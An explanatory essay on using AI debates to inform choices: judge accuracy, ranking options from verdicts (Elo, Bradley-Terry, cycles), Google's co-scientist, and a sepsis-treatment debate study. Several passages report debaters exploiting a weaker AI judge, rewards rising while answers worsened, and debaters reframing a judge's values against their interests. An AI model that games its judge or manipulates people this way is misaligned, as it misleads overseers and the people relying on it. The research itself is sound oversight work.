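Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique helped but later rebuttals added nothing. They tested this on programming solutions, which either work or don't, so a judge can test the critic's objection directly. Other decisions may need the rebuttals, even though stopping after one critique would take less computation. In the holiday example, stopping after Alice's first objection would have ruled out Bali over a passport problem that Bob could solve.

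### When the better persuader wins

Kovařík and Carey propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. By this standard, a design fails if a sufficiently skilled debater can win with a wrong answer, even if judges usually do well.

There is some evidence that judges choose more accurately when debaters are more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found this, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a weaker tendency in the same direction on a wider range of questions. The second group rated debaters by how often they beat each other, as in chess. Arguing for the right answer was often an advantage, but the advantage did not grow with the debaters' skill except in tasks where the judge could not see the article being debated.

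The human experiments with AI debaters probably make debate look better in this respect than it is. The two sides were copies of the same model, so neither was the better persuader. Developers had also trained these models to be honest, which may put the one defending a false answer at a disadvantage. And the debaters mostly used legitimate tactics. When Rahman and colleagues used AI models to classify the tactics in their debates, pointing to conflicting evidence was by far the most common, while building rapport and telling stories were rare.

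In a real decision, the debaters may be less evenly matched. Suppose an employee argues for keeping the current supplier and an AI system argues for a cheaper one. The system never gets tired and can produce a polished reply to anything. If it wins, the manager won't know whether the cheaper supplier is better or the employee is a worse debater. None of the human experiments above put a person against an AI system, so they don't show how well judges choose in such a debate. Giving the employee an AI system to help prepare the case would at least make the debate more even.

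Training debaters could make the problem worse. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. Answers to mathematical problems became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that training with a critic led to less of this exploitation than training without one. The two findings are compatible, because a critic can reduce exploitation without eliminating it.

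Debaters who choose their own claims may be harder to judge than those in the experiments. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned fixed statements, so their results reflect average performance. A debater who looks for a false claim that people are especially ready to believe could mislead judges more. Voudouris and colleagues consider this worst case crucial. It is also more relevant than average performance to someone who has to make a single expensive decision and expects one side, such as a salesperson's AI system, to profit from it.

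### From facts to choices

The experimenters knew the right answer to each of these questions. A choice between Alaska and Bali has no known right answer, so nobody can measure what percentage of travellers chose correctly after a debate.

The results should carry over best to factual disputes within a choice. If two debaters disagree about how long it takes to get a passport, the traveller is in much the same position as a judge assessing a claim about masks. The two experiments with AI debaters and human judges on real-world claims suggest a gain of perhaps 7 to 10 points on such a question. Neither experiment tested the part of a choice that depends on what the traveller wants.

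Carro and colleagues deliberately left out subjective questions. They could have measured whether a debate changed people's minds, but that would not have shown that anyone's judgment had improved. Buhl and colleagues also exclude value judgments, so their safety case doesn't support letting a debate decide what matters in someone's life.

An earlier paper by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did use subjective questions, and measured how persuasive the debaters were. Its main result is also its title, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. This is a problem for debates with assigned sides. If a model leans towards Bali, the traveller may hear a better case for Bali for that reason alone. Having two copies of the model swap sides won't expose this, because both copies have the same leaning. A debate between different models might expose it if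 one of them leans towards Alaska.

Michael and colleagues point out that when a question is ambiguous, the right answer depends on the judge's situation, values and goals. The debaters need to know these, work them out or ask, but they may also try to change how the judge sees them. For example, Bali's debater could persuade the traveller that the point of a holiday is to be warm. Everything it then says about the weather may be true, leaving Alaska's debater no false claim to refute. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater could use such a framing to lead judges to an answer that goes against the judges' interests.

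The traveller can guard against this by listing their priorities before the debate and rereading the list afterwards. If their priorities have changed, the debate may have taught them something important, such as that long flights are miserable with small children, but they should be able to say what they learned.

Uncertainty is a further difference. In the experiments, a judge who thought an answer 55% likely to be right did well to choose it. That doesn't work for decisions. Suppose that a trip to Bali is worth 100 to the traveller, Alaska 80 and staying at home nothing, and that without a passport in time the traveller who booked Bali stays at home. If *p* is the chance that the passport arrives, Bali is the better choice only if

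100*p* > 80

so the traveller should be more than 80% sure. A judge who is 55% sure has the right view of the passport and should still book Alaska.

This makes accurate confidence more important for decisions than it was in the experiments, where judges' confidence was not very accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who had read a debate and put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. A traveller who was overconfident in the same way would feel 85% sure of the passport and book Bali, when a 75% chance makes Alaska the better choice. In the other two human experiments, judges were better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, but they were still overconfident when they felt most certain.

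Researchers can test debates about choices, but every method has a weakness. Experts can rate the options in advance, as five specialists did for the sepsis experiment, but their priorities may differ from the patient's. The graders in the management experiments could assess a strategy only on paper. Researchers could also ask people months later whether they regret their choice, but a good decision can turn out badly by chance, and people who worked hard on a decision may be reluctant to admit regret.

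A better test might compare the choice people make after a short debate with the one they make after studying the same options for several days. If debate works, these two choices should match more often than they would if people had received a recommendation instead of a debate. This would measure whether debate helps people reach their own considered view faster, but it would not detect mistakes they still make after several days.

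## Turning verdicts into a ranking

A debate over whether to visit Alaska or Bali ends in one verdict. A traveller who is also considering Hawaii and Norway has to hold more debates and find a way to combine the verdicts.

In a knockout, the loser of each debate drops out and the winner debates another winner. Every debate removes one option, so *n* options take *n* − 1 debates. In a full round, every option debates every other option once, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 debates.

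| Options | Debates in a knockout | Debates in a full round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 28 |

Each of Carro and colleagues' debates would take at most two and a half minutes to read. At that rate, seven debates take about 18 minutes and 28 take 70. Other formats fall in between. *EvoSci* (2026), which presents a system for generating research ideas, has a language model compare ideas in pairs for five rounds and gives an idea one point for each win. Eight options would take 20 comparisons.

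### How often the best option wins

Suppose the judge picks the better option in 75% of debates, whichever two options are compared, and a mistake in one debate doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The best of four options has to win two debates to win a knockout tournament, so its chance is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The best of eight has to win three, so its chance is about 0.42.

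Holding each debate three times and taking the majority verdict raises the judge's accuracy on each pairing from 75% to 84%, by the same formula as for panels of three judges. The best of four options then survives with a probability of about 0.71, and the best of eight with 0.60. Four options take at most nine debates and about seven on average, because a third debate on a pairing is needed only when the first two give different verdicts.

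A full round finds the best option no more often than a simple knockout, even though it has twice as many debates. Across the 64 possible sets of verdicts from six debates, the best option has a 42% chance of winning outright, a 31% chance of tying for first place and a 27% chance of finishing behind another option. If the traveller draws lots to break ties, the best option wins 56% of the time, the same as in the knockout.

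The traveller does learn more about the other options from the extra debates. Second place in a knockout is weak evidence that an option is second best, because in a third of all draws the two best of four options meet in their first debate and one of them is eliminated. A full round can also reveal ties, which a knockout can't.

### When the judge repeats a mistake

All these figures assume that the verdicts are independent, but a judge's habits can lead to the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a judge favors confident language and therefore always gets the same quarter of the pairings wrong and the rest right. Holding each debate three times then repeats the same mistakes, so the chance that the best of four options wins stays at 0.56 instead of rising to 0.71.

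A bias can also affect the same option in every round of a tournament. If the best plan takes a long time to explain and the judge dislikes long explanations, it may lose to any rival. If it suits the judge's taste, it may beat them all. The best option wins a knockout of any size 75% of the time if it beats every rival in three decisions out of four and loses to every rival in the rest. A shared bias can therefore make the simple calculation too pessimistic or too optimistic, and repeating the debates doesn't help in either case.

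Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, simulate the same problem for scientific studies that all rely on AI. Each study's estimate is the sum of the true value, the study's own error, and a bias that all the studies share. As the number of studies grows, their separate errors average out, but the shared bias remains.

Repeating a debate with different debaters may not make the verdicts independent. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) found that language models judging debates on questions that divide people tended to keep their initial stance whichever models were debating. An organiser who repeats a debate should therefore change the judge too, ideally to one with different weaknesses.

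Comparing a judge's consistency with its accuracy can help reveal repeated mistakes. A judge that is right 75% of the time, with independent errors, will give the same verdict on the same pair in 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of repeats. In *Robin* (2025), which describes an AI system that proposes treatments for diseases, the model judge chose the same hypothesis in 88% of repeats, and human experts did so in 61%. With independent errors, 88% would require an accuracy of about 94%. If a judge like this is much less accurate than that on past decisions with known results, it is probably repeating its mistakes, so its consistency is no reason to trust it.

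### From verdicts to scores

A count of wins treats a win over a weak option like a win over a strong one. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each option a positive strength *s* and assumes that option *i* beats option *j* with probability

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

The strengths are then the numbers that make the actual verdicts most likely. Suppose that Bali wins three of four debates against Alaska, and Alaska wins two of three against Hawaii. Strengths of 6 for Bali, 2 for Alaska and 1 for Hawaii fit these results exactly, since 6/(6+2) = 3/4 and 2/(2+1) = 2/3. The model also predicts that Bali would beat Hawaii 6/(6+1) of the time, or about 86%, although no debate has compared the two.

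This can save a lot of debates, but it assumes that one number is enough to predict how an option will fare. Hawaii may have an unusually good argument against Bali in particular, for example that an American traveller doesn't need a passport to visit Hawaii. The prediction would then be wrong, and the traveller could only find out by holding the debate.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, express the same idea through differences instead of ratios. If the options have ratings *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ, the expected score of option *i* is

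*E*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

An option with three times the strength of another leads it by 191 points, and one with twice the strength leads by 120. If Hawaii is rated 1,000, Alaska would be rated 1,120 and Bali 1,311.

Elo ratings usually change after every debate. The new rating is the old one plus *K* × (result − *E*), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *E* is the expected result, and *K* sets how far one verdict can move a rating. If two options both start at 1,200 and *K* is 32, the winner rises to 1,216 and the loser falls to 1,184. Updating after each debate is convenient when new options keep arriving, but the same verdicts in a different order can give different ratings. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts at once avoids this problem.

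The Bradley-Terry model has a different weakness when there are few debates, because the best-fitting strength for an option that has won every debate is infinite. With four options, one debate per pair and a judge who is right 75% of the time, some option wins all three of its debates in 62.5% of full rounds. Statisticians usually deal with this by adding a fraction of an imaginary win and loss to each option's record. This keeps the strengths finite, but the gaps between them then depend partly on the fraction the statisticians chose.

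More debates are the better remedy, though a traveller won't want many. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) estimates that a new debater's Elo rating becomes relatively stable after about 15 debates. Even then the ratings are rough. For one model, the 95% confidence interval reached 69 points above the estimate, and a 69-point lead raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. These ratings are for debaters, and options may need more or fewer debates, but if four options each debate every other option once, each gets only three debates.

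### When the verdicts run in a circle

Sometimes no ranking fits the verdicts. Suppose that a traveller cares about wildlife, warmth and an easy journey, and ranks three destinations on each:

| | Wildlife | Warmth | Journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Bali | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Hawaii | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

In each debate, the traveller picks the destination that is better on two of the three criteria. Alaska beats Bali on wildlife and the journey, Bali beats Hawaii on wildlife and warmth, and Hawaii beats Alaska on warmth and the journey. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they form a cycle.

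A knockout hides this. With three options, one has to sit out the first debate, and here that option always wins. Whoever picks the first pair therefore decides where the traveller goes, perhaps without realising it. If Alaska and Bali debate first, Alaska wins and then loses to Hawaii. If Bali and Hawaii debate first, Bali wins and then loses to Alaska.

Elo ratings can conceal it too. If all three start at 1,200 and the debates take place in the order given above, Hawaii ends at 1,200.8, Bali at 1,200.7 and Alaska at 1,198.5. Software that sorted the options by rating would put Hawaii first only because it won the last debate. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength, which reflects their equal records, but a reader might conclude that the three holidays are much alike.

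Model judges produce cycles as well. *ELSPR* (2025) describes them as a significant problem even for GPT-4, and reports that earlier researchers tried six prompts with limited success. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that many evaluations compare every candidate with one fixed baseline, which works only if there are no cycles, and recommends tournaments instead. A company makes the same mistake if it debates each new plan only against the current one, because it learns which plans would be an improvement but very little about which is best.

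A cycle can also happen by chance. If a judge is right with probability *p* in each pairwise debate among three options, and the errors are independent, the chance of a cycle is *p*(1 − *p*), or about 19% for a judge who is right 75% of the time. So the organiser should first repeat the three debates, with a different judge if possible.

If the cycle persists, the organiser should tell the traveller that no order fits the verdicts and show which criteria decided each one. The choice depends on how much each criterion matters, which only the traveller can say. Dropping the least convincing verdict would produce a ranking but hide this. A traveller who cares more about warmth than about the other two criteria together should go to Bali. If the traveller can't say how much each criterion matters, they have still learned that all three destinations are defensible, and could choose by price.

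It also helps to consider how large the differences are. Counting criteria gives a slightly easier journey the same weight as a far easier one. If the traveller gives each destination points on each criterion and adds them up, the totals can tie but can't form a cycle. The traveller may find those points hard to give, though, and pairwise debates are attractive partly because they don't require them.

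### Google's AI co-scientist

The best-known ranking by simulated debate is in Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents built on the Gemini 2.0 model that proposes research hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues describe it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, which *Nature* published in May 2026. A scientist states a research goal, some agents generate and criticise hypotheses, and a ranking agent runs a tournament:

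1. Each new hypothesis enters with an Elo rating of 1,200.
2. The ranking agent tends to pair similar hypotheses, and gives priority to new ones and those with high ratings.
3. For highly rated hypotheses, the agent simulates a scientific debate over several turns, which covers matters such as novelty, correctness and whether an experiment could test the idea. For the rest it makes a quicker comparison in a single turn.
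4. The verdict changes both ratings.
5. Other agents combine and improve the leading hypotheses, and the results enter the tournament as new competitors.

This method puts the most effort into the contests near the top, where a mistake does the most harm. But one model writes both sides of the debate and then picks the winner, so if it can't detect a flaw, probably neither side will mention it and the verdict won't account for it.

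Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against difficult science questions with known answers, and found that answers with higher ratings were more often right. This is useful evidence about the tournament, although it is easier to check whether an answer is right than whether a research idea is the most promising.

In *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025) tested drugs against liver scarring, using small lumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Two of the three drugs that the co-scientist had recommended worked. The later journal version reports tests of 25 drugs, and the effective ones were the same two, plus three that researchers already knew to reduce scarring. Several of the people who ran the tests work for Google, so this isn't an independent check.

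The liver study also tests the suggestions more than the ranking. Experts selected three of the top-ranked hypotheses for it. To evaluate the ranking, the laboratory would also have needed to test hypotheses from the bottom of the list. If two out of three of those had also worked, the tournament would have added nothing.

Such tests are slow and expensive, and *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal". More researchers have compared AI systems' judgments with experts'. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from the scientists' own recent papers, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. No language model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists', where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the researchers turned the ratings into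 pairwise comparisons, the best general-purpose models for predicting human preferences agreed with the scientists about half the time.

At 55% accuracy, the best of four options wins a knockout 30% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. However, Bao and colleagues did not test the co-scientist, and none of their judges held a debate. They also measured accuracy against scientists' opinions, and found that scientists prefer ideas that resemble their own. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better, agreeing with biologists about which idea was more novel in 69% of pairs.

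Other comparisons look more favourable. In *Robin*, a model judge compared every pair in lists of up to 25 hypotheses (as many as 300 pairs), and the Bradley-Terry model turned the verdicts into a ranking. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. But the developers had used experts' choices to write the judge's instructions, so some agreement was to be expected. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which used only ten pairs of research reports, a model judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of verdicts, while the experts agreed with each other on 58%.

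*Before the Action* (2026) reports 1,500 pairwise comparisons by experts and a model judge. The experts' and the judge's rankings of AI models had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, meaning they put about 95% of pairs of models in the same order. For biomedicine, tau was 0.53, or about 77% of pairs. Each model was judged on many hypotheses, so individual mistakes partly cancelled out, which would not happen in a ranking of single hypotheses.

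### Comparing pairs and scoring singly

An organiser could skip the tournament and have a judge score each option from 0 to 100. Eight options would then take eight judgments, and the scores couldn't form a cycle. But model judges often rank options differently when they score them one at a time than when they compare them in pairs.

One reason is that single scores bunch together. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about 20 different values and gave 67% of pairs identical scores. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it nearly always picked a winner. Its single scores had tied on 3,662 pairs where one response was better by the paper's reference standard. When it compared those pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was 78.5% accurate, so it evidently detected differences that didn't show up in the scores.

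*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), by contrast, found that two smaller models picked winners in direct comparisons between answers they scored almost the same. The average score gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. On many questions with tiny gaps, the winner often changed when the researchers asked again. These models seem to have picked a winner because the format required one.

The two findings are compatible if the first set of pairs contained real differences and much of the second did not, or if GPT-5 is a better judge. An organiser can't tell from a single verdict which situation they are in. Repeating the comparison in both orders helps, and so does letting the judge declare a tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) instead gives judges finer scales and uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible score. Both changes reduced the conflicts between scores and pairwise verdicts.

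The format of a debate also affects what the judge hears. A debater arguing for Alaska over Bali will talk about Bali's weaknesses, whereas a judge who scores Alaska alone may never think about warmth. Pairwise debates therefore suit a final choice among a few serious options. For cutting 100 proposals to ten, scoring each one separately takes much less work and is suitable provided the organiser doesn't treat a one-point gap as meaningful.

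### Scoring options from a graph of arguments

A score can also be calculated from the arguments themselves, without a judge's verdict. Researchers in computational argumentation draw a graph in which each argument is a point and arrows show which other arguments it supports or attacks. Every argument has a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is on its own. A formula then combines this score with the strengths of the argument's supporters and attackers to give its final strength.

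A common formula is DF-QuAD, which *PeerArg* (2024) applies to the peer review of scientific papers. If several supporters have strengths *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, their combined strength is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…

and the attackers' combined strength *A* works the same way. With no supporters, *S* is 0. An argument with base score *b* then has the final strength

*b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if *S* is at least as large as *A*,

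*b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if *A* is larger.

Take "go to Bali" as the claim at the centre of the graph, with a base score of 0.5, and three arguments around it. "Bali is warm" (0.6) supports the claim. "The passport won't arrive in time" (0.8) attacks it. "Expedited service takes two weeks" (0.9) attacks the passport argument, whose strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. Bali therefore scores

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.08) = 0.76.

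Without the reply about expedited service, the passport argument would have kept its full 0.8 and Bali would have scored 0.40. Each option gets a graph like this, and the organiser ranks the options by score.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) has a language model write the supporting and attacking arguments, then applies the DF-QuAD formula. The formula always produces the same result from the same graph and base scores, so a person who disagrees can change one argument's base score and see exactly how the conclusion changes. This is impossible with a judge's overall impression. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several models and accepts a claim if it scores at least 0.5. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) adds a third result, "uncertain", for claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly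 false.

All three papers deal with whether claims are true. Ranking options requires more accurate scores, because a small error that leaves two options on the same side of 0.5 can still put them in the wrong order. The choice of formula can also affect the ranking, and *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) lists several alternatives to DF-QuAD. One is quadratic energy, which subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters'. If the difference is *d*, the score moves by the fraction *d*²/(1 + *d*²) of the way from the base score towards 1, or towards 0 if the attackers are stronger, so a small difference has very little effect.

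Suppose that the claim for Alaska also has a base score of 0.5, and a single argument, "the glaciers are spectacular" (0.5), supports it with no attackers. The two formulas put the destinations in opposite orders:

| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Bali | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Alaska | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Neither is wrong. They embody different views about how far a reply cancels an objection, and few travellers will have a view on that.

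A debater can also raise an option's score by making one point in three wordings, unless somebody merges the duplicates. Under DF-QuAD, two supporting arguments of 0.6 have a combined strength of 0.84, and three have 0.94. Alaska may also have done well in this example only because nobody attacked the argument about its glaciers. An argument graph is probably more useful for finding which disputed argument would change the result than for the ranking it produces.

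### When a shortlist is better

People who read a ranking assume that each option is better than the one below it. A knockout gives little evidence for the order below first place, and a full round of single debates gives only slightly more. With four options and the judge who is right 75% of the time, 37.5% of full rounds end with no option winning all its debates and two or three tied for first. If the organiser keeps every option that ties for first, the list contains the best option in 73% of all full rounds, compared with 56% if the organiser forces a single winner. A longer list is bound to include the best option more often, but it is still useful because the traveller can study two or three options more closely.

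The organiser should also treat a pair as tied if the verdict changes when the speaking order does. *LLM-RankFusion* (2024) does this with model judges, but warns that such ties don't always mean the two items are equally good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons on which judges are inconsistent often matter least for getting the ranking right. The inconsistency matters little if two holidays are so alike that the traveller would enjoy either. But a judge may also be inconsistent because nobody knows whether the passport will arrive, and then one holiday could be much worse than the other.

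The case for leaving a list unranked is clearest when people disagree about values. Radharapu and colleagues asked models questions such as whether it is better to have a large social circle or a few close friends. The models often gave a neutral answer when asked directly, but were much more likely to take a side when they judged two answers or a debate, even though they could declare a tie. A tournament with a model judge can therefore produce a confident order for options that informed people would rank differently, and an organiser who sees only the final ratings won't be able to detect that disagreement.

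A ranking is fine for deciding what to look at first, and the co-scientist largely uses its ranking this way. For the decision itself, a shortlist should include the strongest unanswered objection to each option and what would settle the choice. The traveller might read that Bali and Hawaii both beat Alaska, that the verdict between Bali and Hawaii changed with the speaking order, and that Bali is the better choice only if the passport office can confirm a date before the fare goes up on Friday.

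## A worked case: debating treatments for sepsis

Researchers have rarely had AI debaters argue about what to do rather than what is true. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, did so for sepsis treatment, where a doctor must repeatedly decide how much fluid and vasopressor to give. They wanted a program whose prescriptions a doctor could check from a few facts about the patient instead of the whole record.

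This is an early result. The debaters were small neural networks that exchanged no words, and no doctor took part. But the paper covers every step, from the options to how the verdict is used, and has numbers for most of them.

### Six facts from a patient's record

Sukovic and Radanovic used the records of 18,585 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care admissions. Just over 6% of the patients died. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour windows, 13 on average, and each window has 44 features, such as heart rate, urine output and age. Fluid and vasopressors each have five dose levels, starting at none, so a doctor has 25 possible treatments in each window.

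A debate compares two of them:

1. Each debater gets one treatment to defend. Both can see all 44 features.
2. The debaters take turns revealing a feature and its value, until they have revealed six. Neither may repeat a feature.
3. A proxy judge, also a neural network, receives the six values and gives each treatment a score for how well those values justify it.
4. The debater whose treatment scores higher wins.

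If *J*(*a*, *E*) is the judge's score for treatment *a* given the evidence *E*, the payoff of the debater defending *a* against *b* is

+1 if *J*(*a*, *E*) > *J*(*b*, *E*)

0 if the scores are equal

−1 if *J*(*a*, *E*) < *J*(*b*, *E*)

and the other debater gets the opposite.

As in Irving and colleagues' experiment with pixels, the debaters can't lie, because every value comes from the record. They also can't explain anything, so a debater can rebut a low blood pressure reading only by revealing another value that changes how the judge interprets it. The judge doesn't know which debater revealed which value.

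To train the judge, Sukovic and Radanovic paired the treatment each patient had received with another picked at random from the remaining 24. The judge received six randomly chosen features and learned to score the real treatment higher. The Bradley-Terry model turned the scores into probabilities.

### Rewarding treatments that win debates

Sukovic and Radanovic also used the debates to train a policy, a rule that picks a treatment for any patient in any window. They first trained a baseline policy on the patients' outcomes alone. Its reward, r_e, was +15 when a patient survived and −15 when one died, with smaller adjustments along the way for organ failure and for lactate, a substance that tends to build up in the blood in sepsis.

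They then trained further policies on a mixed reward:

r = (1 − λ) · r_e + λ · r_d

Here r_d is the reward from a debate between the new policy's treatment and the baseline's, with a value of 5 if the new policy's treatment wins and −5 if it loses. The number λ sets how much the judge's approval counts in the policy's reward compared with the patient's outcome. It ranges from 0, where the policy learns only from outcomes, to 1, where it learns only from debates and its reward doesn't depend on whether the patient lives.

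Values in between are harder to interpret than they look, because survival is rewarded only once, while a debate can be rewarded in every window. With λ at 0.25, survival has three times the weight of justification. Yet over 13 windows, a policy that won every debate would collect 0.25 × 5 × 13 = 16.25 from the debates and 0.75 × 15 = 11.25 from the patient's survival, ignoring the smaller adjustments and a slight discount on later rewards. So even the lowest nonzero setting that Sukovic and Radanovic tried could give the judge more influence than survival. *medR* (2026), which also deals with rewards for clinical policies, warns that small changes in such weights can change a policy profoundly.

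The new policy chose the same treatment as the baseline about 49% of the time with λ at 0.25 and about 35% with λ at 1. When the two differed, the judge increasingly preferred the new policy's treatment as λ rose. Estimated survival fell only slightly, even with λ at 1. But the judge's preference is weak evidence that the treatments were easier to justify, because the policies had been rewarded for choosing treatments this same judge preferred.

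Sukovic and Radanovic also trained policies with a judge that saw all 44 features. These policies agreed with the clinicians' choices about as often as the policies trained through debate, but did better on estimated survival as λ rose. The six features therefore left out some useful information, but apparently not much.

### How much the debaters helped the judge

The main test was how often the judge preferred the treatment that the clinician had actually given. Guessing would give 50%.

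| Who chose the features | Agreement without an opponent | Agreement against an opponent trained to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | 65% | – |
| SHAP | about 70% | – |
| Agent trained alone | nearly 90% | 38% |
| Agents trained in debate | nearly 90% | about 85% |

The rise from 65% to nearly 90% is the most striking result, but it came from a test in which an agent picked all six features to support the clinician's treatment. The judge saw only one side of the case, the side the researchers had defined as right. The test shows that well-chosen facts can help a weak judge a lot when whoever chooses them already knows the right answer.

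The last column is a better test of debate. For each kind of agent, Sukovic and Radanovic trained an opponent, which they call a confuser, to persuade the judge to prefer the random treatment. The agent and its confuser each revealed three features. When the agent had trained alone, agreement fell to 38%, so the judge usually preferred the random treatment to the clinician's. Agreement stayed near 85% with agents trained in debate.

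This comparison wasn't quite fair to the agent trained alone, which had to reveal its three features before the confuser replied, while the debate agents took turns and could respond. Sukovic and Radanovic also tried a version of the lone agent that took turns, and it did even worse. But that version had been trained to choose six features and now got only three, so this test wasn't quite fair either. The confusers were also smaller networks than the agents they opposed, and stronger ones might lower the 85%.

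Shorter debates gave similar results. With four features instead of six, agreement was about 59% when the features were random and almost 90% when an agent chose them to support the clinician's treatment.

### Why practice against an opponent helps

An agent that trains alone learns to find the facts that most impress the judge, but not whether those facts still impress the judge after an opponent responds.

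Suppose a debater is arguing for a vasopressor and against more fluid. It can reveal either that the patient's blood pressure is low or that the patient's oxygen level is poor, which suggests that the lungs may not cope with more fluid. To use invented numbers, revealing the blood pressure puts the vasopressor ahead by 5 points, and revealing the oxygen level puts it ahead by 3. The opponent then reveals that the patient has had very little fluid so far, which offers another explanation for the low blood pressure. The vasopressor falls 2 points behind if the debater revealed the blood pressure, but stays 1 point ahead if it revealed the oxygen level.

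If *M* is the debater's lead, *e* its evidence and *r* the reply, the agent trained alone looks for

max over *e* of *M*(*e*)

and picks the blood pressure, because 5 is more than 3. An agent trained in debate looks for

max over *e* of [min over *r* of *M*(*e*, *r*)]

and picks the oxygen level, because 1 is more than −2.

Sukovic and Radanovic trained debaters for this in two ways. In the first, the agent argued with a copy of itself, which they updated every 100,000 steps. In the second, they trained the agent for 4,000 steps, then trained a separate opponent against it for 100,000, and repeated this cycle 500 times. This gave the opponent plenty of time to find a weakness before the agent changed again. Both methods kept agreement near 85%.

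Practice helps in this way only if the facts interact. If their effects on the judge added up independently, the fact about fluid would lower the debater's score by the same number of points whichever fact it had chosen, and the debater could always lead with the most impressive one. The large gap between 38% and 85% therefore suggests that this judge's response to one feature depended heavily on the other features presented. That may reflect real medicine, since a doctor would also interpret low blood pressure differently after learning how much fluid the patient had received, but it may equally reflect quirks of a small network that the agents learned to avoid or exploit.

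Kenton and colleagues saw a similar weakness in language models trained without a critic: the models' rewards kept rising while their answers got worse. But Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals after the critic's opening statement added nothing. Both results can be right, because practice against an opponent can improve a debater's opening statement even if the judge gains nothing from hearing the rest of the debate.

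### The comparison with SHAP

SHAP is a standard method for explaining a model's output. It estimates how much each feature contributed by comparing outputs with and without that feature, averaged over many combinations of the others. Sukovic and Radanovic showed the judge the six features with the largest SHAP contributions to a policy's decision. Agreement was about 70%, barely better than with random features.

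But the debaters had spent their whole training learning what convinces this judge, while SHAP had no access to the judge. SHAP measures which features influenced the policy's decision. A doctor who suspects that a prescription rests on a faulty blood test needs that information, and debaters are not rewarded for giving it. Still, the result shows that the features that explain a decision can be poor evidence for it.

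Lists of important features haven't had much influence on real doctors either. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors sepsis cases, some with a dose suggested by an AI and some with a dose and the features behind it. The suggested dose alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the dose with an explanation shifted them by 85. Several doctors said the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible. Six features chosen by debaters would look much the same on a screen, and nobody knows whether doctors would find them more convincing.

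### What counted as the right treatment

Sukovic and Radanovic explicitly assumed that a human judge would always prefer what the clinician had done. This let them run thousands of debates without paying anyone to judge them. It also means that "justified" in their results effectively means "what a clinician probably did".

Clinicians' choices are often an unreliable guide to the best treatment. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment in fewer than half of their decisions, although those cases were unusually hard. Recent trials have not settled even the basic question of whether to give a lot of fluid early or hold back, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. So when a debater wins by arguing for the clinician's treatment, that treatment may still be a mistake.

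The random alternative is a bigger problem than it sounds, because many random treatments are ones no doctor would consider. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that on a similar grid of 25 treatments, clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. Yet 20 of the 25 treatments include a vasopressor. Imagine a judge that knows nothing about the patient, always prefers the treatment without a vasopressor, and tosses a coin when both treatments include one or neither does. At those frequencies, it would agree with the clinician

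0.85 × (20/24 + ½ × 4/24) + 0.15 × (½ × 19/24) ≈ 84%

of the time. That is far better than the proxy judge's 65% and about as good as the 85% that the debate agents managed against a confuser.

Patients in Sukovic and Radanovic's study may have received vasopressors more often, but the crude rule would reach 65% even if clinicians had avoided vasopressors in only half of the windows. The proxy judge knew which treatments it was comparing and could in principle have learned the rule, so 65% looks like a low baseline, and the debaters would have had less to add to a better judge.

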